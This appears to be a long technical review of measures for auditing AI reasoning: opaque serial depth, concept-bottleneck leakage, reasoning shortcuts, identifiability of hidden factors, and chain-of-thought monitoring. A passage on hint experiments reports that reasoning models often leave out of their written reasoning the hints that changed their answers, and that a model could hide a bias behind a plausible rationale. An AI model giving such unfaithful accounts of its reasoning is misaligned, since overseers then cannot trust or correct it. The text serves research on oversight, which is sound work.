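The definition is most useful for comparing architectures, because constant factors matter less there. With $L$ layers, states of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these rates of growth:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
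| Transformer with $N$ unreadable latent thoughts | $L N(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Model with persistent opaque memory | no bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

When a transformer writes out its reasoning, a longer text lengthens the longest chain of hidden computation only slightly, because the model has more positions to attend to. A recurrent network carries a state from each token to the next without writing it out, so the chain can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. With 60 layers and 131,072 tokens, almost all of its length comes from the text. A model with a persistent memory of saved states can read an entry, work on it and write it back in one conversation after another, so any amount of hidden work may lie behind an entry.

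Sheffield and colleagues make an exception for recurrent designs such as Mamba and DeltaNet. The definition measures depth by the shallowest circuit, and the recurrence in these designs is simple enough that a parallel calculation gives the same result at only moderately greater depth. Looped models can instead be deeper than they appear. Running the whole stack $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$, but if different loops also share their stored attention states, the depth grows with the number of tokens.

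The third row of the table depends on whether latent thoughts count as unreadable. If vocabulary projection makes them interpretable, a Coconut model is no deeper than an ordinary one. DiffusionGemma's depth depended on the same kind of judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide whether a node is readable. An auditor can test whether people, or a language model standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from the node's contents. She can also examine what the node was rewarded for in training. If it was trained to imitate human text, and no other incentive worked strongly against this, its contents probably mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that both methods leave a good deal to judgement. Even a readable node shows the computation at only one point. If one draft from a diffusion model gives the answer as 8 and the next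 gives 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

### A rule for what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that a company could apply before training. Their measure, NLS depth, is opaque serial depth with "natural-language-rooted" nodes as the interpretable nodes.

For a node to qualify, the model must have begun with pre-training that taught it to produce human-understandable material there. "Human-understandable" is meant broadly and includes code, images and text from other models. The node's possible outputs must also stay the same, with almost every token having got its meaning from that pre-training. This excludes Coconut's vectors, abstract chain of thought and mixtures of several tokens. The developer must not alter the model so that it treats the tokens as some other type of data. Training must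 also never pass error signals back through the node as though it were a continuous quantity, although the other conditions should already ensure this.

The condition about other types of data closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could use a natural language autoencoder, which turns hidden states into text and back, to convert the top-layer state into a long passage and feed the recovered state into the next pass. Every intermediate product would be text, but with enough words the recovered state would nearly match the original, and the system would reason in hidden states just as Coconut does.

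Ordinary later training doesn't disqualify a node, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. This is deliberate, because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. A low NLS depth therefore guarantees that a model's long calculations pass through tokens that once had ordinary meanings, but not that the tokens still have them. Text diffusion models that pass only words between rounds also get a low NLS depth, although Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the models' drafts would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

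For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, states of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of products in the matrix multiplications. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$,

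$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the context adds 60 to the depth, or about 1%, while doubling the layers doubles it. If the same model runs through 100 latent thoughts before it writes anything, the depth is $100 \times 5{,}160 = 516{,}000$.

That increase is much larger than the growth in conventional models. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and in most of them depth closely followed the number of layers. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If that number grows as the square root of training compute, and compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth rises by a factor of $5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$ a year and doubles every three to four years. At that rate, conventional models would take about 23 years to gain the factor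 of 100 that the latent thoughts add at once. Sheffield and colleagues don't know the depth of closed models, but would be surprised if any with written reasoning exceeded twice the open maximum.

### Where the measure goes wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a much greater measured depth than similar models. Each of its 61 layers twice applies a procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each use adds 100 to the depth, for a total of $100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$. But each use takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't be used to compute a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call counting this added depth a flaw in their definition.

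They suggest that a company could simply explain such a case, or that the measure could use larger gates, with inputs of 256 bits instead of 32. Two such inputs would hold all 16 numbers, and the repeated rescaling would count as one step. Larger gates would need other safeguards, because otherwise they could absorb whole learned parts of a network. They also report that without these procedures the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter. Its depth is still over 9,000, while their formula gives about 5,000 for an ordinary 61-layer model, so the rescaling doesn't seem to explain the whole anomaly. They consider Kimi-K3's high figure, which comes from its DeltaNet layers, a real but modest cause for concern.

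Depth also doesn't measure how much hidden computation runs in parallel. If a company already had models with long hidden reasoning and let a large group of them exchange hidden states instead of text, the longest path might grow only somewhat, while the total hidden computation would grow with the group's size. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure for this case, the largest number of computing operations in any system whose parts communicate without readable tokens.

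The depth figures in the two papers are not comparable, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only simple gates, while Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit values. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and applying a ReLU takes three gates in sequence under the first rule and one under the second. With this and similar savings, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 in the earlier paper. The choice of gates also explains most of the difference between the 5,160 for the imaginary 60-layer model and the 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

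For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, measuring both the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn that ratio into a number of steps.

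## Whether a labelled step carries only its stated meaning

Labels are meant to fix what a message means, which limits on width and depth do not do. A strict concept bottleneck gives an auditor a full account of what the later layers used only if each slot holds the information its label describes and nothing more. In 2021, two groups of researchers showed that slots often hold extra information, called leakage.

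### How a score can give away the answer

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate the problem with a model that has to tell cats from dogs. The data contain equal numbers of each, and the model's only two concepts are "fur" and "tail". Every animal has both, so the true concept values are always $(1, 1)$, and a model given only these values could do no better than chance.

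But the slots hold numbers between 0 and 1. In an invented example, the model gives every cat 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and every dog 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail. A reader sees two confident, correct concepts for each animal. The final layer subtracts the tail score from the fur score, gets $+0.02$ for cats and $-0.02$ for dogs, and classifies every animal correctly.

Joint training rewards this. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering one score from 0.97 to 0.95 raises the loss by $\ln(0.97/0.95) \approx 0.02$, while ending the guessing lowers it by up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A heavier penalty on concept errors may not help, because the final layer can compensate for a smaller gap by multiplying it by a larger number.

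The trick also means that an accurate correction can make the answer wrong. If someone looks at a dog and sets its fur score to exactly 1, the difference becomes $1 - 0.97 = 0.03$, and the model changes its answer from "dog" to "cat".

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the output $y$ that the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ hold beyond what the true concepts $c$ hold:

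$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

For the cats and dogs, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reused the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of one concept gave a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so the single slot must have carried far more information than its label describes. Models that learned the concept without regard to the grade had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, much closer to those from the true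 concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird in both independently and jointly trained models. This is weaker evidence, and they say the mapping tools may not suit this task.

However, separate training does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value for both concepts was always no. After training it, they trained a second network to judge from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

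Training did not reward the first network for conveying whether a number was odd or even. But its "is a 4" score depends on how much an image looks like a 4, so the scores roughly record where each image lies among the others. The "is a 4" score followed the main direction of variation in the images fairly closely (a correlation of -0.72), and that direction alone can tell odd from even 86% of the time.

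Labelled slots carry more unstated information when the labels omit a concept the task needs. In another of their experiments, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had labelled slots for only two of them. The two true labels determine the answer when they agree and leave even odds when they differ, which gives an ROC-AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two slots also predicted the sign of the third number, with an ROC-AUC of about 0.75, although the true labels contain no information about it. Because the slots were entangled, one concept appeared to matter more to the answer than it did.

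Havasi and colleagues looked at what leakage does to the concepts themselves, using the bird photographs and counting a prediction as correct only if all 112 attributes were right at once. "Soft" models pass on scores, and "hard" models pass on only yes or no. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Species right | All attributes right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8 | 48.1 |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 82.7 | 47.9 |
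| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 82.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 79.5 | 68.0 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7 | 81.4 |

The joint model with the weaker concept penalty named the species correctly in four cases out of five but almost never got the attributes right. In this dataset, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, so a model that inferred species from attributes could hardly produce this result. When the researchers supplied all the true attributes, the joint and sequential soft models still made mistakes, because the corrections removed the leaked information that the final layer relied on.

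### Putting a number on leakage

Makonnen and colleagues estimate their formula by training two classifiers. One predicts the output from the true concepts, the other from the true and predicted concepts together, and the difference in their losses is the estimated leakage. The researchers tested this on artificial data with 30 settings of built-in leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the real amount, but a few in the smallest settings were negative, although true leakage cannot be. The choice of classifier also affected the estimates considerably. A classifier that is too weak to find a pattern in the scores will miss the leakage, so how far a low estimate can be trusted depends on how much effort went into finding a capable classifier.

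*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as the model's accuracy minus the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. For the cats and dogs, this is 100% minus 50%, or 50%. The measure detects leakage only when it raises a model's accuracy above that maximum. The full set of bird attributes almost determines the species, so the maximum is close to 100%, and the joint model would score zero despite getting only 0.1% of its attribute lists right.

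*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage in the concepts least relevant to the answer, where it should be easiest to see. The method ranks concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, then trains two simple classifiers on the lowest-ranked concepts, one using the true values and the other using the model's. If the model's values predict the output better, they contain extra information. The paper gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young", which helps it recognise men.

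*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, with one training run per design. It measures leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the output than the concept's true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that represent concepts more richly, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the output from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing pushes its concepts to carry extra information about the output. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if an auditor also has evidence that the concepts influence the output.

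### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The obvious fix is to use hard concepts, which pass only yes-or-no values to the final part of the model. In Havasi and colleagues' version, that part learns from the true values. In use, the model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values according to its concept probabilities, answers for each set and averages the answers. In the cats and dogs example, it would draw "fur, tail" for both animals almost every time, so it would have to guess between them, as it should with only those concepts.

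On the bird data, hard concepts lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with the best joint model. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from a patient's vital signs, they lowered it by 1.4 points. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of this loss by predicting the concepts in sequence, using earlier predictions to inform later ones, so that a model that has predicted "scales" can rule out "fur". The bird model was then only one point behind, and the hospital model was half a point ahead of the soft ones. Training took roughly five times as long for the birds and seven times as long for the hospital records.

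*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls hard concepts an ad hoc information bottleneck, but the bottleneck is still fairly wide. 112 yes-or-no slots can carry 112 bits, while naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, captured more about the images than expected. Rounding partly protects the hard model, and so does training its final layers on true concepts, because those layers then never learn to read a private code.

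Both of those datasets came with complete sets of concepts. To check for completeness, Havasi and colleagues use the ratio

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

which is 1 when the input $x$ holds nothing further about the output once the concepts are known. It is 0 for the cats and dogs. Adding concepts until $C$ reaches 1 removes one reason for leakage, but somebody has to work out which concepts are missing and then label them. It doesn't remove every reason, since the joint models leaked on these two datasets although $C$ was already 1. Havasi and colleagues put the remaining gap between soft and hard models down to predicting each concept separately, which is why predicting them in sequence helped.

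A side channel can carry information that the labelled concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues put 100 unlabelled yes-or-no units beside the labelled bird concepts. Hard models trained on only some of the concepts then matched the accuracy of leaky joint models, and correcting the labelled concepts still worked. The developer can also average out the side channel so that the answer depends only on the labelled concepts, but accuracy then falls to what those concepts support. The unlabelled units in Steerling-8B and in the text generator of Sun and colleagues have much the same role. An auditor can't read a side channel, but she can measure how much the output depends on it, which is very hard to do with information hidden in the second decimal place of the value for "fur".

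Some methods try to keep soft scores while removing the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) produces the scores with Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that flows from input to concepts. It reports less leakage, even after removing many of the concepts, and higher accuracy for both concepts and outputs. The gain in accuracy can't hold in general, because if the concept set is incomplete, a model that leaks nothing can't do better than the true concepts allow. Any accuracy above that has to come through leakage or a side channel.

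### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts this conclusion but argues for controlling leakage rather than eliminating it. It argues that most real datasets lack labels for important concepts, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. In what the paper calls benign leakage, the representation of each concept has two parts. When a person corrects the concept, the correction overwrites the part that holds information about that concept and leaves the other part unchanged. This second part supplies the information missing from the labels.

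To encourage this, he adds a loss term. During training, the true concepts $c$ replace the model's own predictions, and the model pays for any error that is left in the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer after the replacement, $f$ is the part of the model that computes the output, and $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the usual output loss. The model does best if it reads the concepts from the slots where the corrections arrive and uses the rest of the layer for everything else.

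He tested this on the birds, using only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units. The model got 73.3% of species right, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the side channel, and it predicted the concepts almost as well. He also compared the five bottleneck units that weighed most in favour of each species in the two models. The models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, about as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent bottlenecks that differ only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.0.

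This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections are compatible. It helps an auditor less if they want to know everything behind an answer, because nearly 26 points of that accuracy come from unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even without leakage, a model's predictions can't be fully explained from an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still worth having. A partial explanation is enough for a radiologist who wants to correct a misread bone spur, which Espinosa Zarlenga's model allows. But someone looking for reliance on a forbidden cue, such as a patient's race, would have to search the unlabelled units using the tools of factor recovery. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate worry but leaves them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

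### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A leaky concept usually still has roughly the right meaning but carries extra information. A model can also learn concepts with entirely wrong meanings and still get every answer right. Researchers have studied this mostly in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network reads concepts from raw input and fixed logical rules compute the answer from them. The training data often has labels only for the answers, and developers hope that the rules will make the network learn the intended concepts.

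*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, connect shortcuts to the optima of the loss function. A network that has learned a shortcut is already at an optimum, so training does not move it towards the correct concepts.

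Take a network that reads handwritten digits, one image at a time, and a fixed program that adds two readings. The training data has four kinds of pairs, each with its correct sum:

| Pair of images | Correct sum | Readings under a shortcut | Sum of the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 6 | 7 | 2 and 5 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 4 and 5 | 9 |

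The network has misread every digit but still got every sum right. Given the new pair 1 and 3, it would read them as 2 and 4 and answer 6 instead of 4.

Let $\delta_d$ be the error in the reading of digit $d$. The sum of digits $a$ and $b$ is correct only if $\delta_a + \delta_b = 0$. For all four pairs to sum correctly, 1 and 3 must have the same error $t$, and 4 and 6 must have the error $-t$, but $t$ itself is not determined. If readings must lie between 0 and 9, $t$ can be any whole number from $-1$ to 4. This gives six solutions, and all except $t = 0$ misread the digits.

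Adding examples of the pair 3 and 3 with the sum 6 removes this freedom, because it gives $2\delta_3 = 0$, so $t = 0$ and every digit is right. The pair 1 and 3 with the sum 4 has the same effect, as does labelling one of the images as a 4. More examples of the original four pairs don't remove the freedom, and neither do further pairs of 4 or 6 with 1 or 3. The result also depends on the network classifying each image separately. If it processed both together, it could label every pair that adds up to 5 as "0 and 5", and no set of correct sums would rule that out.

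In general, let $S$ be the set of true concept combinations that occur in training, $\beta$ the fixed rule, and $\alpha$ any systematic relabelling that the network is able to learn. The task excludes shortcuts of this type if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \in S$$

holds only when $\alpha$ leaves every concept in $S$ as it is. Developers can work towards this by training on more varied combinations, by adding a task with a different rule for the same concepts, by labelling a few concepts directly, or by restricting what the network can see at once.

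Checking that a task has no reasoning shortcuts is hard when the task is large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints and proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. A particular suspected shortcut can be tested quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts for every task. Finding the smallest change that would repair a task is also computationally hard.

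*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder failure, in which the model satisfies a rule trivially. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian can't break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that people are likely to take the names of concepts at face value. A car that has to stop for both pedestrians and red lights could confuse the two and still stop whenever it should, so an auditor who tested only its decisions would find nothing wrong. If engineers then reused the car's concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights, the ambulance would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive into them.

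### Hints that a written explanation omits

In a written chain of thought, each sentence's label is its ordinary meaning. To test whether the text gives the real reasons for an answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

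Anthropic used six kinds of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and developers have changed their training a good deal since, so these percentages may be well off for current models. Results also vary with the set-up. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that experiment used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Other researchers also found frequent unfaithfulness with ordinary prompts that contained no planted hints.

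Defenders of monitoring reply that a text can be incomplete and still useful. A model can adopt a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the suggestion down. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed the hints so that a model had to calculate something before it could use them. The models' reasoning then almost always showed that they were using the hint. This fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning has to pass through the text, and it suggests that the simple hint tests understate how much of a complicated plan an overseer would see.

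The reply is narrower than it may seem. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, and cites work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. The work found large differences between model families. A recruiter's model, for instance, could favour one group of job applicants and still write a sensible paragraph about qualifications, because the bias may need no more calculation than the professor's remark did. Text can also carry more than its plain meaning, and training pressure can make it less informative.

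## When hidden factors can be recovered uniquely

Like the developers of the digit-reading network, auditors who look for factors in hidden states may face several sets of factors that fit the data equally well. The auditors often have less information for choosing among them, because tools such as sparse autoencoders work without labels. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which only one set fits, apart from trivial changes such as order and scale.

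### Linear mixing

The theory is clearest when the mixing is linear. Suppose a saved state $x$ equals $Az$, where $z$ holds independent factors and $A$ is a fixed matrix. The auditor has many examples of $x$ but knows neither $A$ nor $z$. Take two factors, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45° gives

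$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

and these are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. With $R$ for the rotation, $x = Az = (AR^{-1})(Rz)$, so the factors $u$ with the matrix $AR^{-1}$ produce exactly the same data as the factors $z$ with the matrix $A$. If $z_1$ were a running total and $z_2$ the number of new recruits, $u_1$ and $u_2$ would be blends of the two, and nothing in the states would mark them as wrong.

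Now let each factor be a coin flip, equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The four possible pairs are the corners of a square. After the same rotation, $u_1$ can be $\sqrt 2$, $0$ or $-\sqrt 2$. When $u_1$ is $\sqrt 2$, $u_2$ must be $0$, but when $u_1$ is $0$, $u_2$ is either $\sqrt 2$ or $-\sqrt 2$. The blends therefore depend on each other, so an auditor who assumes independent factors can reject them.

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the data determine the factors up to order and scale if the factors are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian and the mixing loses no information. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this result. It usually looks for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian, since a blend of several independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves.

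### Nonlinear mixing

A network's layers are not linear. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be any invertible function, independence is not enough to recover the factors uniquely, because one can always construct independent factors, whatever produced the data. Given two observed numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $y_1$ be the share of all cases with a smaller $x_1$, and let $y_2$ be the share with a smaller $x_2$ among the cases that have the same $x_1$. Both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $y_1$ gives no information about $y_2$. But $y_1$ is a rescaled version of $x_1$, which is generally a mixture of the true factors.

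Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about networks meant to give each factor in the data its own number. The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one by stretching each independent factor until it has a Gaussian distribution, rotating the result, and undoing the stretching. Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one example has the values 0.50 and 0.84. Stretching turns them into about 0 and 1, the rotation gives $-0.7$ and $0.7$, and undoing the stretching gives 0.24 and 0.76. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones and can produce the same data, but a change in either old factor alters both new ones. As *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) points out, a representation that separates one set of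 factors must therefore mix up the other set.

The theorem rules out success only for methods with no built-in assumptions about models and data, and real methods have such assumptions. To see how much these help, Locatello and his co-workers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The models generally acquired the statistical properties that their training losses encouraged. But the researchers could not identify the models with well-separated factors without labels, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model lacks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the usual measures of separation don't always agree.

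### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One remedy is to observe another variable that affects the factors' distribution. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the data come from two known groups. In group A both variances are 1, and in group B they are 1 and 4. The 45° rotation still gives independent factors in group A, but in group B the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so the auditor can rule the rotation out.

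Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. Their auxiliary variable can be a time index, the history of a series or any other available information. They train a classifier to tell real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs in which they have shuffled the auxiliary variable, and recover the factors from what the classifier learns. A later theorem, which Khemakhem and colleagues prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), has these conditions in plain words:

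1. Once the auxiliary variable is known, the factors are independent, and each follows a distribution from a standard family (the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian) with $k$ adjustable parameters.
2. Different factor values never produce the same data, apart from noise of a well-behaved kind.
3. For $n$ factors, the auxiliary variable takes at least $nk + 1$ values, and these change the parameters in sufficiently different ways.

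For two models that fit the data equally well, certain functions of the factors, such as a Gaussian factor's value and its square, must then match up to a linear transformation. Under further conditions on the mixing, the factors can differ only in their order and in a separate rescaling of each. For two Gaussian factors with varying means and variances, the result requires five values of the auxiliary variable.

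An auditor of CODI already has an auxiliary variable, because she knows whether a state came from the first latent thought or the sixth. The first condition is harder to meet. In the team problem the model gets 16 by doubling 8, so the two results are not independent, even when the position of each latent thought is known. Most reasoning has this kind of dependence, since later steps use earlier ones.

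Methods that use interventions suit such cases better because they can allow factors to influence each other. If an experimenter can change one factor at a time, the resulting differences in the data help show which factor is which. But an auditor directly controls only the question. Changing 5 recruits to 6 turns the 8 into 9 and the 16 into 18. To change the 16 alone, she would have to edit the hidden state, and to do that cleanly she would already need to know where the 16 is.

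A third assumption is that each factor affects only some of the observed numbers. Let $x_1 = z_1$, $x_2 = z_2$ and $x_3 = z_1 + z_2$, which gives four connections between factors and data. Writing the same data in terms of the rotated factors gives five, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each depend on both factors and $x_3 = \sqrt 2\, u_2$ depends on one. Any other rotation gives six, unless it only swaps the factors or flips their signs. An auditor who prefers the fewest connections would therefore choose the right pair, even though both factors are Gaussian.

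### Thoughts shared between models

The uniqueness result closest to reasoning uses sparse connections. In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider several language models, or agents, that discuss a problem. Agents normally exchange text, but the researchers want them to exchange the factors behind their hidden states. The paper calls these factors "thoughts", but they are different from the fed-back states that Coconut uses.

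The model is $H = f(Z)$, where $Z$ holds the factors and $H$ joins the hidden states of all the agents, each taken at the last token of that agent's answer. $f$ is unknown but must be smooth and invertible. A factor belongs to an agent if it affects at least one number in that agent's state. In one example, two agents choose how to get to the airport. One cares about luggage and speed and picks a car, while the other cares about speed and punctuality and picks a train. Speed is a shared factor, and luggage and punctuality are private.

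The theorems also require that the connections vary enough between cases to reveal their full pattern, and that the fitted model reproduce the distribution of $H$ exactly under a penalty on the number of non-zero connections. Then, for any two agents, the recovered shared factors contain nothing from the factors that only one of them has, and each agent's recovered private factors contain nothing from the other agent's factors. The pattern of connections, which shows what factors each agent has, is also correct up to relabelling. The theorems don't require an auxiliary variable or a particular distribution of the factors.

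Zheng and colleagues note that full recovery is known to be impossible under such basic assumptions, so they aim only to separate groups of factors. If both agents cared about cost as well as speed, those two factors could stay mixed together. Comparing more pairs of agents helps, but the guarantees about pairs don't extend to separating two factors that exactly the same agents hold. Such factors may be common, since agents that have read the same question could each carry some trace of every factor in it.

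In practice, the researchers train an autoencoder with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|H - \hat f(\hat Z)\|^2 + \|J_{\hat f}\|_1$$

where $J_{\hat f}$ records how strongly each factor affects each number. The second term penalises the total strength of the connections, because their count is hard to train on. On artificial data with one shared and two private groups of factors, the autoencoder separated the groups, and a version without the second term did not. It also recovered most factors in eight larger tests with up to 1,024 of them.

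They then tested five language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on math problems, with three agents debating for two rounds. An adapter turned the recovered factors into extra input vectors for each agent. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen 3-1.7B got 43.6% right alone, 75.8% with an earlier method that fine-tunes the agents, and 93.0% with shared factors. They report that their method consistently beats the alternatives, but on GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 68.4% with it and 69.2% with fine-tuning.

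These tests don't show that the autoencoder found the models' real factors, because nobody knows what those are. The two comparison methods pass no hidden states between agents, so some of the gain could come from sharing a summary of those states, even one that blends the factors together.

### Sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity. A factor may affect every number in the state, but only a few factors are active at once. Start with the easy case, in which the dictionary $D$ is already known and the auditor only has to find the strengths $z$ in $h = Dz$. Let every direction have length 1, and let the coherence $m$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different directions. A classical theorem, which David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003, states that a representation with fewer than

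$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

active directions is the only one that sparse. With $m = 0.1$ the limit is 5.5, so up to five directions can be active.

The proof uses the fact that any set of fewer than $1 + 1/m$ directions is linearly independent, because the directions overlap too little to cancel out. If two different representations gave the same $h$, their difference would be a combination of directions that adds up to zero, which requires at least $1 + 1/m$ directions. Two representations that each use fewer than half that number have too few directions in total, so they cannot give the same $h$.

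The small dictionary used earlier to illustrate sparse autoencoders, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, has a coherence of 0.8, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only when one direction is active. Uniqueness can fail when two are active. For example, the state $(1.6,\ 0.8)$ is the sum of the first and third directions, both at strength 1, but also of the first at strength 1.6 and the second at 0.8.

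Real dictionaries exceed the limit by a wide margin. A typical research example has 4,096 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. Forty active directions would require a coherence below $1/79$, or about 0.013. But that many directions cannot all be nearly at right angles in 768 dimensions, and the Welch bound shows that their coherence must be at least about 0.033. Even for an ideal dictionary of this size, the theorem could guarantee unique recovery with at most 15 active directions. However, the theorem covers the worst possible combinations of directions, which a model may never use.

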